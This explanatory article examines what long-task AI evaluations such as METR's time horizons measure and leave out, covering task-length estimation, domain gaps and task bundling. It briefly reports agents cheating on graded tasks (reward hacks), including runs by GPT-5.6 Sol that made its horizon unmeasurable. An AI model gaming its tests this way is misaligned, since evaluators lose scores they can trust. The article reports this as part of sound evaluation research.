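# What Long-Task Evaluations of AI Leave Unmeasured

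## How the length of a task is measured, and what sustained capability means

Long-task evaluations test how large a piece of work an AI system can finish without human help. The systems tested are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so they can act, see the result and act again. An evaluator gives the agent a written task and grades what it produces.

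The best-known tests of this kind come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. METR reports its results as a time horizon, the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time on test tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

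Researchers had previously tracked progress mostly with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which a model gets a score. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher David Rein said that the problems in one benchmark tend to be about equally difficult, so early models fail nearly all of them and later models solve nearly all of them. Researchers then move to another benchmark that shares no common scale with the first, which makes it hard to compare models over long periods. Human working time offers a common scale, since people can time both a three-second question and an eight-hour project. Rein also wanted a measure that could account for why models solved mathematics olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight.

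### From timed people to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which starts from a collection of tasks that a program can grade. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, writing a short program that converts data from one format to another by inferring the conversion rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs on a graphics processor about 30 times faster and still does everything it did before.

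METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. Each timed attempt is a human baseline. For the original study, METR collected over 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. These people know the field but not the project, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. METR had no usable baseline for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated the time instead.

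The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Rein's reason is that completion times spread out roughly on a logarithmic scale, and one very slow person would otherwise dominate the estimate.

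METR leaves failed human attempts out when it calculates a task's length, though only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on tasks longer than a minute. If three professionals fail at a task and a fourth finishes it in an hour, its length is one hour, the same as if all four had finished it in an hour. Rein told AXRP that failures carry information about difficulty, but that METR would need many more attempts per task to use it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an independent reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, puts the typical number at about four attempts per task. It also found that 29% of the tasks in METR's newer collection have a length supplied by an expert, because timed attempts were missing or too few had succeeded.

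Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, raised a related worry. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for someone who knows how, but the equation seems harder. METR gives the two tasks the same length because it times only people with the right training. Rein agreed with this description but defended the result. Models have plenty of expertise, so he wanted to exclude it and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he said this was hard to define.

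Next, the agent attempts each task several times, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page of current measurements, lists six runs per task. Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent got a passing score in a way the designers did not intend.

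METR records each result as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only these two outcomes. Others produce a score, such as the speed of a program, and METR counts the result as a success if the score meets a threshold set at human level. For most of these tasks, the threshold is a target score that the human baseliners also had to reach. For the eight-hour research problems, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

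At this point every task has a length, and every agent has a success rate on it. METR fits a curve for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fitted values are h and β. h is the 50% time horizon, because the bracket is zero when t equals h, and σ(0) is one half. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Large families of similar tasks get less weight per task so they do not dominate the fit.

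The formula is easier to work with in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

An agent might have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, which is five times shorter. A success rate of 80% means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. At t = 3.2 hours the ratio h/t is 5, so 5^β = 4 and β = ln 4/ln 5, or about 0.86. β depends only on the ratio between the two horizons. Together, the 50% horizon and β give a success rate for any task length, such as about 92% for a one-hour task and 64% for an eight-hour task. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by 2^(−0.86), or roughly 0.55.

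Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models can complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they can complete 50% of the time, so a model that sometimes finishes a day's work may be dependable only on tasks of an hour or two.

A model with a 50% success rate at some task length may succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a model can do at all, and repeated attempts would not remove it.

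The fitted curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. The step from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that equal multiples of the time horizon need not be equal gains in ability. This matters for interpreting future week-long or month-long horizons on the same scale.

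### The tasks in METR's suites

The original suite of March 2025 had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and ranged from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each; in one, the agent must repair a neural network after the part that represents words has been scrambled. The other 66 were single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote these to measure old models such as GPT-2, from 2019, whose horizon was two seconds.

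In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, grading programs had errors, or agents could cheat too easily. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of these.

Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered those of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Kwa and colleagues had written that they trusted the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model, because an easy or hard selection of tasks shifts all the models together. The January revision shows that the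 slope also depends on the selection. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and said it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

### The latest horizons and the 16-hour ceiling

As of the September 2026 version of its measurements page, METR had last added a model on 8 May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page on a commentator's website, lists the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The ratio in the last column is calculated by simple division.

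| Model | Developer | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | 6.3 |
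| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so the choice of success rate can reverse the order of two models. This reversal may be noise, because the intervals overlap widely and METR fits a separate β for each model. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with one β shared by all models predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so no reversal can occur.

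When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Metavert, drawing on a report in The Decoder, explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. With so few tasks at that length, a handful of results determine where the curve crosses 50%. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from about one working day to almost seven, so the suite can support no stronger estimate than "at least 16 hours."

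Cheating makes measurements at the upper end even harder to interpret. In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, by Metavert's account, got about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three results robust.

METR has since moved to longer tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says the new tasks include more open-ended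 ones and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. It also reports that the exponential trend continued, while models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Those figures are third-hand and come without an interval, so they are much weaker evidence than the table above. They do not conflict with the 16-hour warning, which applied to the January suite.

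Two other METR publications from the same month concern how much AI speeds up research rather than time horizons. One, mentioned by Newsroom America, is a heavily redacted study on whether AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The other, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a machine learning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up. These figures measure how long people take when working with a model, whereas a time horizon is based on how long people take to do the task themselves.

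### Working time, running time and calendar time

According to METR's own page, the horizon measures the difficulty of a task in the hours a human expert would need, not how long an agent can work alone. A 16-hour horizon is easily misread as the latter, and Metavert's page comes close to this when it describes METR as measuring how long a system can work before it needs human intervention.

Human working time counts only the hours a person spends on the task, so 16 hours is two working days. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 hours, although a calendar month has over 700. The agent's running time is how long the agent takes from start to finish. METR does not publish exact figures because they vary with the model's hosting company and the set-up, but it says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Agents often write in one attempt what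 a person would write and correct in stages, and they have less to look up. An agent four times as fast as a person would need four hours for a 16-hour task.

Calendar time is the time that passes between the start of a task and its end, including nights, queues, and waiting for other people. For example, one METR evaluation requires about 1,000 agent runs, which in theory take about a day. In practice, the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check suspicious runs.

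A task that is long by one of these measures may be quite short by another. Even if the report of week-long tasks is right, an agent several times faster than a person would finish one in roughly a day of continuous running, so the result would not show how the agent performs in its second week of running.

### Sustained capability

Sustained capability is the ability to carry one coherent piece of work to a good end over days or weeks while maintaining its goal, context and quality. A collection of small jobs does not count. METR likewise treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. Its model of a long task is the repair of a complex system in which each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

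The time horizon does bear on this ability. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and observed that agents seemed to fail more often at stringing actions together than for lack of the skill or knowledge needed for a single step. Kwa and colleagues found failures of this kind in a sample of failed runs. An early GPT-4 model repeated an action that had not worked in 12 of 31 failed runs. OpenAI's later o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in 16. The later model's failures came from harder tasks, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. Still, a model that stops repeating its mistakes and persists with a task will get a longer horizon and be better at work that lasts for weeks.

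But a task can take people a long time without requiring much persistence. Rein described one in which the agent must break a modified version of MD5, an old method for computing a short fingerprint of a file. Solving it requires knowing the published attacks, picking the right one and adapting it. He called the task more "expertise-heavy" than dependent on a long series of actions. A model that has already learned these attacks could get credit for many hours of human work after a fairly short chain of steps. The time horizon therefore reflects a mix of sustained capability, knowledge and speed, in proportions that vary from task to task.

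Four further limits affect what long-task results show about sustained capability:

- The tasks come mostly from software and reasoning, and a horizon measured there may not hold for other kinds of work.
- Evaluators cut the tasks out of the shared context, people and responsibility of real jobs, and grade them by clean signals such as a test that passes or fails.
- The test environments are static, meaning that they do not change significantly unless the agent changes them.
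- Hardly any evaluation has followed an agent's performance on a single piece of work over weeks.

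## Results from software and reasoning tasks, and other kinds of work

A measured time horizon depends on the kind of work the tasks come from, which is called domain specificity. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so Nguyen and Fithian describe the time horizon as a measure of capability at software tasks, linked to one particular suite.

Someone who applies the horizon to other kinds of work may be making a claim about its level or its trend. The level claim is that a model with a 12-hour horizon in software also has a horizon of about 12 hours in, say, accounting. The trend claim is that the accounting horizon doubles about as often as the software one, even if it is much shorter. In a January 2026 post for METR, one of the original study's main authors wrote that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. He still defended the slope of the long-run trend, but only for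 software and research tasks, so the trend in other fields needs separate evidence.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

The broadest direct test of both claims is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025. METR reused nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people. It then fitted the same kind of curve as in its original study, with a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

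Most benchmarks publish only one overall percentage per model, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. For these, METR assumed the same steepness as in its own suite, where each doubling of task length raises the odds of failure about 1.8-fold, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. Where scores for single tasks or difficulty groups were available, METR estimated both values from them. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if, for most models, the odds of failure rose by less than a factor of 1.28 per doubling, because task length then predicted difficulty too weakly.

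The leading models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, competitive programming and METR's software tasks. These horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's tasks were in the middle of the group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months.

METR looked at computer use through OSWorld, where an agent operates a desktop computer from images of the screen, and WebArena, where it operates websites from the code of the page. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks but grew at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. The OSWorld paper had reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failed attempts examined. The agents often planned the right steps but clicked in the wrong place. METR notes that inaccurate clicking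 might not explain the poor results on WebArena.

The time horizon for self-driving grew at a different rate, doubling only about every 20 months. METR took crowd-sourced records of how far Tesla cars travelled before the driver had to take over, converted miles into minutes at assumed speeds, and counted an hour without a takeover as success at an hour-long task. Drivers may use the system mainly on roads where they expect it to work well. The estimate also covers only Tesla, not self-driving as a whole, and METR thinks that Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead.

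METR warns that any single result is noisy. One reason is that many benchmarks had no timed human attempts. For competitive programming, a METR researcher used the times he remembered from practising for job interviews: 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. For one of the mathematics benchmarks, he timed himself on 28 questions. OSWorld had only overall scores, so its horizon depends on the borrowed steepness. Several other horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in their benchmarks.

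The choice of domains is a bigger problem for the trend claim. Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and METR thinks it plausible that developers pick domains where progress is likely soon. Both tendencies would favour domains where AI is improving quickly. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the benchmarks. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it had looked mostly at work that models were already good at.

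The horizons of 50 to 200 minutes are out of date, since METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on its own suite in May 2026. The ratios have held up better. METR's January 2026 post repeated the 40-to-100-fold gap for visual computer use and added that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### How far a slower field trails

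If a field's horizon is r times shorter than software's, it needs log₂(r) doublings to reach software's current level. For r = 50 that is about 5.6 doublings, or 23 months if each takes four months and 40 months if each takes seven. The lag stays constant as long as both fields double at the same rate. For example, if software's horizon were 16 hours, the other field's would be 19 minutes. After 23 months of four-month doublings, the other field would reach 16 hours, but software's horizon would also have grown by a factor of 50.

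Suppose instead that software doubles every a months and the other field every b months. After t months the gap is

r × 2^(t/a − t/b)

The table applies this to a field that starts 50 times behind.

| Software doubles every | Other field doubles every | Time until the other field reaches software's present level | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 23 months | 50-fold |
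| 7 months | 7 months | 40 months | 50-fold |
| 4 months | 7 months | 40 months | about 300-fold |
| 4 months | 20 months | 113 months | about 1,400-fold |
| 7 months | 4 months | 23 months | about 8-fold |

In the last row, the other field would overtake software after about four and a half years. A 50-fold difference in level therefore matters less for long-range forecasts than it may seem, provided the growth rates match. If the rates differ, today's ratio soon becomes useless for forecasting. At the 20-month doubling time METR found for Tesla, a field that starts 50 times behind software would take more than nine years to reach software's present level.

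Evidence on growth rates outside software is limited. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates horizons across a broader set of domains for models that are not allowed to write out their reasoning (chain of thought) before answering. It found a doubling time of 373 days, compared with 182 days in METR's work. Growth also varied between domains, though the estimates for single domains were noisy. The slower growth may be due to the ban on written reasoning as much as to the wider mix of tasks, so the result does not show that models improve half as fast on broader work as on software.

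Automation of physical work has advanced much more slowly over the long run. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that each year for the past 50 years, robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they could not do before. At that pace, they would need about 34 years to become able to do half of what remains. This estimate measures the share of tasks robots can do, not the length of those tasks, so it can't be compared directly with METR's doubling time. A 50-year average may also be a poor guide to robots that use recent AI models. Still, the estimate makes it risky to assume that physical jobs will follow the software trend.

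### The chess argument

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, used chess to show how badly an inference from one domain can go wrong. Epoch AI credits the example to Tamay Besiroglu. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Chess is a field of skilled mental work, so a researcher in the 1990s could have chosen it for a time-horizon study.
2. The strength of a chess program, expressed as an Elo rating, can be converted into a length of human work.
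3. On this conversion, the programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days, and modern programs have horizons of decades.
4. The programs of the 1990s could not do hours or days of work in other fields.
5. A long horizon in one field is therefore no evidence of a long horizon in another, unless there is a separate reason to connect them.

Chess would have seemed a reasonable choice at the time because some researchers regarded it as highly relevant to building general AI. Epoch AI asks whether today's focus on closed software tasks is a similar mistake.

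The second step is the weakest. Epoch AI calls the link between Elo and time horizon speculative. It thinks the decade-long horizons are probably false, but adds that there is no empirical evidence of how well people play chess over such long periods. The argument does not depend on such extreme numbers, though. METR cites the dates at which programs surpassed people in three popular games: 1997 for chess, 2016 for Go, and 2017 to 2019 for poker. Programs were therefore better than people at chess for about two decades while still worse at Go and poker.

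Chess programs could only play chess, but the same language models can attempt mathematics, science questions and programming, and METR found similar time horizons in all three. This similarity is a reason to connect the results across these fields, but there is much less reason to extend them to computer use, where language models did far worse.

The chess example is also compatible with much of the claim about the trend. Epoch AI considers METR's doubling time more informative than any particular model's horizon, at least for tasks that software-related benchmarks usually capture. When Epoch AI noted that the best systems scored only a little over 40% on OSWorld, compared with about 73% for people, it expected scores above 85% by the end of that year.

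### Where longer tasks are not harder

Both claims depend on a field having a time horizon, a measure that only makes sense where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This holds in software, possibly because longer tasks involve more steps that depend on each other, and the AI can fail at any of them.

Questions about videos seem to lack this structure. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. METR did not conclude that the model had a 17-hour horizon. A question about an hour-long video may take no more steps to answer than one about a short video, since it may concern only a few moments, and a person with a video player can skip most of the rest.

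The relationship between task length and model success can also fail within software. SWE-Lancer is a 2025 benchmark made from paid freelance programming jobs. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 on these jobs had no significant correlation with price, although one would expect higher-paid jobs to take more hours and be harder for a model. METR found this surprising because the benchmark seems to test much the same skills as its own tasks, and in the METR post of January 2026 the author wrote that he still did not know the reason. The result is direct evidence against using pay as a substitute for length. It is evidence against the relationship between length and success only if pay is a good measure of hours, which the result does not establish.

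*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) offers a more specific explanation by comparing document work with programming. The study tested ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks would take a person up to five minutes and the longest two hours or more. Scores range from 0 to 1, with credit for each completed part of a task.

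| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software has the highest score on the shortest tasks and the lowest on the longest, while the document score hardly changes with task length. The longest document tasks included merging five interlinked technical specifications into one without contradictions. A person has to read everything slowly, but an agent can load a file in a single action. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length may need 15 to 25.

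The size of the difference is less certain. Most human times were estimates, which the researchers checked against their own times on a sample. Each run also had limits on the number of steps and the amount of text. These limits hurt the tasks that need the most actions, so they may account for part of the decline in software.

A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found a weak relationship between task length and success across most office work. It tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate from 60% to only about 53%. In METR's data, Mertens and colleagues found a slope four times as steep, so the same increase would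 lower the rate from 60% to about 34%.

Mertens and colleagues then repeated the analysis for each of 22 job families. They found that success fell as tasks got longer in about half of the families, and detected no relationship in the rest. But the slope for computer and mathematical work was close to the average for all jobs, so the subject of the work cannot by itself explain why METR's curve is so much steeper.

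The format of the tasks probably matters too. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or operating software. A task that takes a person two days but ends in a one-page answer may not require a long chain of actions from a model. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because METR's tasks are more deterministic. They also considered errors in the reported task lengths, but the lengths would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

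A flat curve also makes doubling times misleading. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the task length models can handle at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. But with their slope, doubling the length of a task lowers a 60% success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so a model that improves by 2 points doubles the task length it can handle. With a slope four times as steep, the same rate of improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the success rate itself, which rose from 60% to 70% for tasks of about an hour and a half between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Doubling times from two fields are comparable only if the curves are about equally steep.

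### Tests on wider professional work

Two benchmarks from October 2025 compare models' finished work with that of human professionals across many occupations. One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on the kind of work they do. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) reported in *GDPval* that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work, and that scores were rising roughly linearly over time.

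In the same month, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of its projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built this benchmark from 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues explain in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) that GDPval tests tasks many professions share, such as writing and web search, whereas their benchmark tests whole projects. These projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9.

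Most projects came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of past work, each including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The highest automation rate on the leaderboard is now 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With 240 projects, sampling error alone gives Fable 5's score a range of about 12% to 21%. Agents at launch could spend up to $30 per project. The newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved, so some of the increase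 from 2.5% comes from the set-up rather than the models.

These results allow a rough test of the level claim. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours on METR's suite, almost the same as the median length of a Remote Labor Index project. If the horizon carried over, the model should complete about half the projects, but it completed 4.2%. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks have a fixed passing threshold, the Remote Labor Index requires work as good as a paid professional's, and freelancers reported their own hours. Even so, the difference between 50% and 4% is too large to treat a software horizon as a forecast for freelance work in general.

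The Center for AI Safety also looked for a time horizon within the Remote Labor Index and did not find one. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 projects and the other two models on 20 and 15. These are too few successes to rule out a gentle decline like the one Mertens and colleagues found, but a decline as steep as the one METR found should have been visible, at least for Fable 5.

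More recent models do better on some broad tests. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks with verifiable outcomes, drawn from 55 sub-industries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and found that none reached the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

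Even these tests omit much professional work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. It excludes physical labour, work that involves interacting with clients, such as tutoring, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

### When a software horizon is too high or too low

A software horizon tends to overstate what a model can do where the work depends on seeing, pointing, judging appearance or handling objects, because these abilities can fail on the first step of even a short task. A skilled person can quickly transcribe a piece of music or test a video game in real time, but the Center for AI Safety lists both as work that current models cannot do. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* analyzed failed projects and found poor quality in 45.6%, such as childlike drawings, and incomplete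 work in 35.7%. About 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. A design is harder to keep consistent as a project grows, but poor drawing can make even a short project fail.

The error is in the opposite direction for tasks that take people a long time mainly because they read, search or type slowly. Epoch AI gives the example of finding information in texts that would take most people days to read, which models could already do quickly in 2025. Document processing is similar, and so is chess, if one accepts measuring it by time horizon.

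For work where length matters little, a time horizon measured on software tasks can overstate success on short tasks and understate it on long ones. In the model that Mertens and colleagues fitted, the leading systems of mid-2024 gave answers good enough to use on 67% of text tasks that take a person about six minutes and on 44% of those that take about five days. A curve with METR's usual steepness that starts from the same 67% would predict a success rate of about 1% at five days. If it instead matched the 44% at five days, it would predict more than 99% at six minutes.

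## Tasks cut out of the work they belong to

METR's results apply best to software, but even there a test task differs from the same work inside a company. Task bundling means that real tasks share context, people and responsibility, so it is hard to separate one from the rest. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. Someone who maintains a software package can often guess the cause of a new bug from earlier ones and find the faulty code quickly. They also know the organisation's priorities, so they can choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

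Evaluators have to remove most of this context to make a fair test. METR gives agents and contractors the same written instructions and checks that at least one person can complete each task using them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks usually need much less context than an average task in the middle of a larger project.

### Long tasks and batches

A batch is work that many people can easily split into independent pieces and do at the same time, like the thousand one-hour mathematics problems in METR's example. METR also counts a search for needles in a 10-million-word haystack as a batch, however long it would take one person. In a long task such as debugging a complex system, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so people can't simply divide the work among themselves.

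Some work is harder to classify, because whether it counts as long depends partly on the tools available for dividing it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had many Claude agents work in parallel on a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. According to Anthropic, the work was trivial to divide while there were many failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. According to InfoQ (2026), Carlini got around this by having each agent compile part of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one, so different agents found different bugs. The kernel was a long task until Carlini found this way to isolate the faults, and then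 it became more like a batch.

The economist Luis Garicano points out in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that a customer service call about a routine bug can reveal a much harder problem with the account. Each call concerns a different customer, so a company can easily divide the calls among equally capable people, but it can't easily divide them between people and a machine that handles only routine calls, because nobody knows in advance which calls are routine.

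One of METR's own maintenance jobs was to write simple comments in ten Python files. The job is easy to divide by file, and a maintainer did all of it in about five minutes. The three models METR tried never completed it in 30 runs. Kwa and colleagues had the impression that models struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. If that is the reason, each edit required knowledge of the project, even though the edits did not depend on each other.

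METR distinguishes long tasks from batches by the links between steps inside a task. Task bundling also includes links between a task and the work around it, and evaluators remove these links when they write self-contained instructions.

### What an email depends on

Epoch AI used email to illustrate these links between a task and the work around it. In 2025 the best models had time horizons of about an hour on METR's suite, and most emails take less than an hour to write. Models could also write a reasonable-sounding email faster than any person, but people still wrote their own.

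The author went through emails received over the previous year and asked why an AI system had not answered them:

- To reply to an email about a possible job, the system would have to know whether the author was interested and when they were free.
- To follow up on a conversation about a project, it would have to know what the two people had said.
- To give feedback on someone's work, it would need expertise in that particular topic.
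- To advise people interested in Epoch AI's line of work, it would have to know what the work is like and how the organisation runs.

Some of this information is easy to supply, for example by giving the system access to a calendar. Other parts would require regularly recording in-person conversations, which would raise security and privacy problems. The system would also need to know how the person likes to write and which opportunities appeal to them.

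The feedback example is mostly about expertise, so better models could solve it without any change in how people work. The other three depend on facts about particular people and organisations, which a model can't learn from general training. If an evaluator turned one of these emails into a test task, the instructions would have to state the schedule, the earlier conversation and the person's wishes. The model would then only have to do the writing, which was already easy for models, so the result would overstate how well it could handle the inbox.

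A few emails from one inbox can't show how common such cases are. Epoch AI says that it is hard to measure how much bundling matters compared with other obstacles, and that people may also underuse AI.

### Why automating every short task is not enough

Epoch AI also considers an argument that would make task bundling irrelevant:

1. Any long piece of work is made up of steps that take a second each.
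2. An AI system can do every one-second task.
3. If it does all the steps separately, the result is the same as if one person had done the whole.
4. The system can therefore do all work.

Epoch AI finds the conclusion absurd. The third premise, which people making the argument usually leave unstated, is false. A step may take an experienced employee one second only because they have spent the past hour, or the past five years, on the project. Someone given only that step first has to learn what the employee knows. Splitting the work also makes it harder to tell which of many steps caused a good or bad result (the credit assignment problem), and small errors can compound across the steps. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model of how tasks combine into jobs. In that model, the main drawback of splitting work between people is that each recipient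 has to reconstruct what came before.

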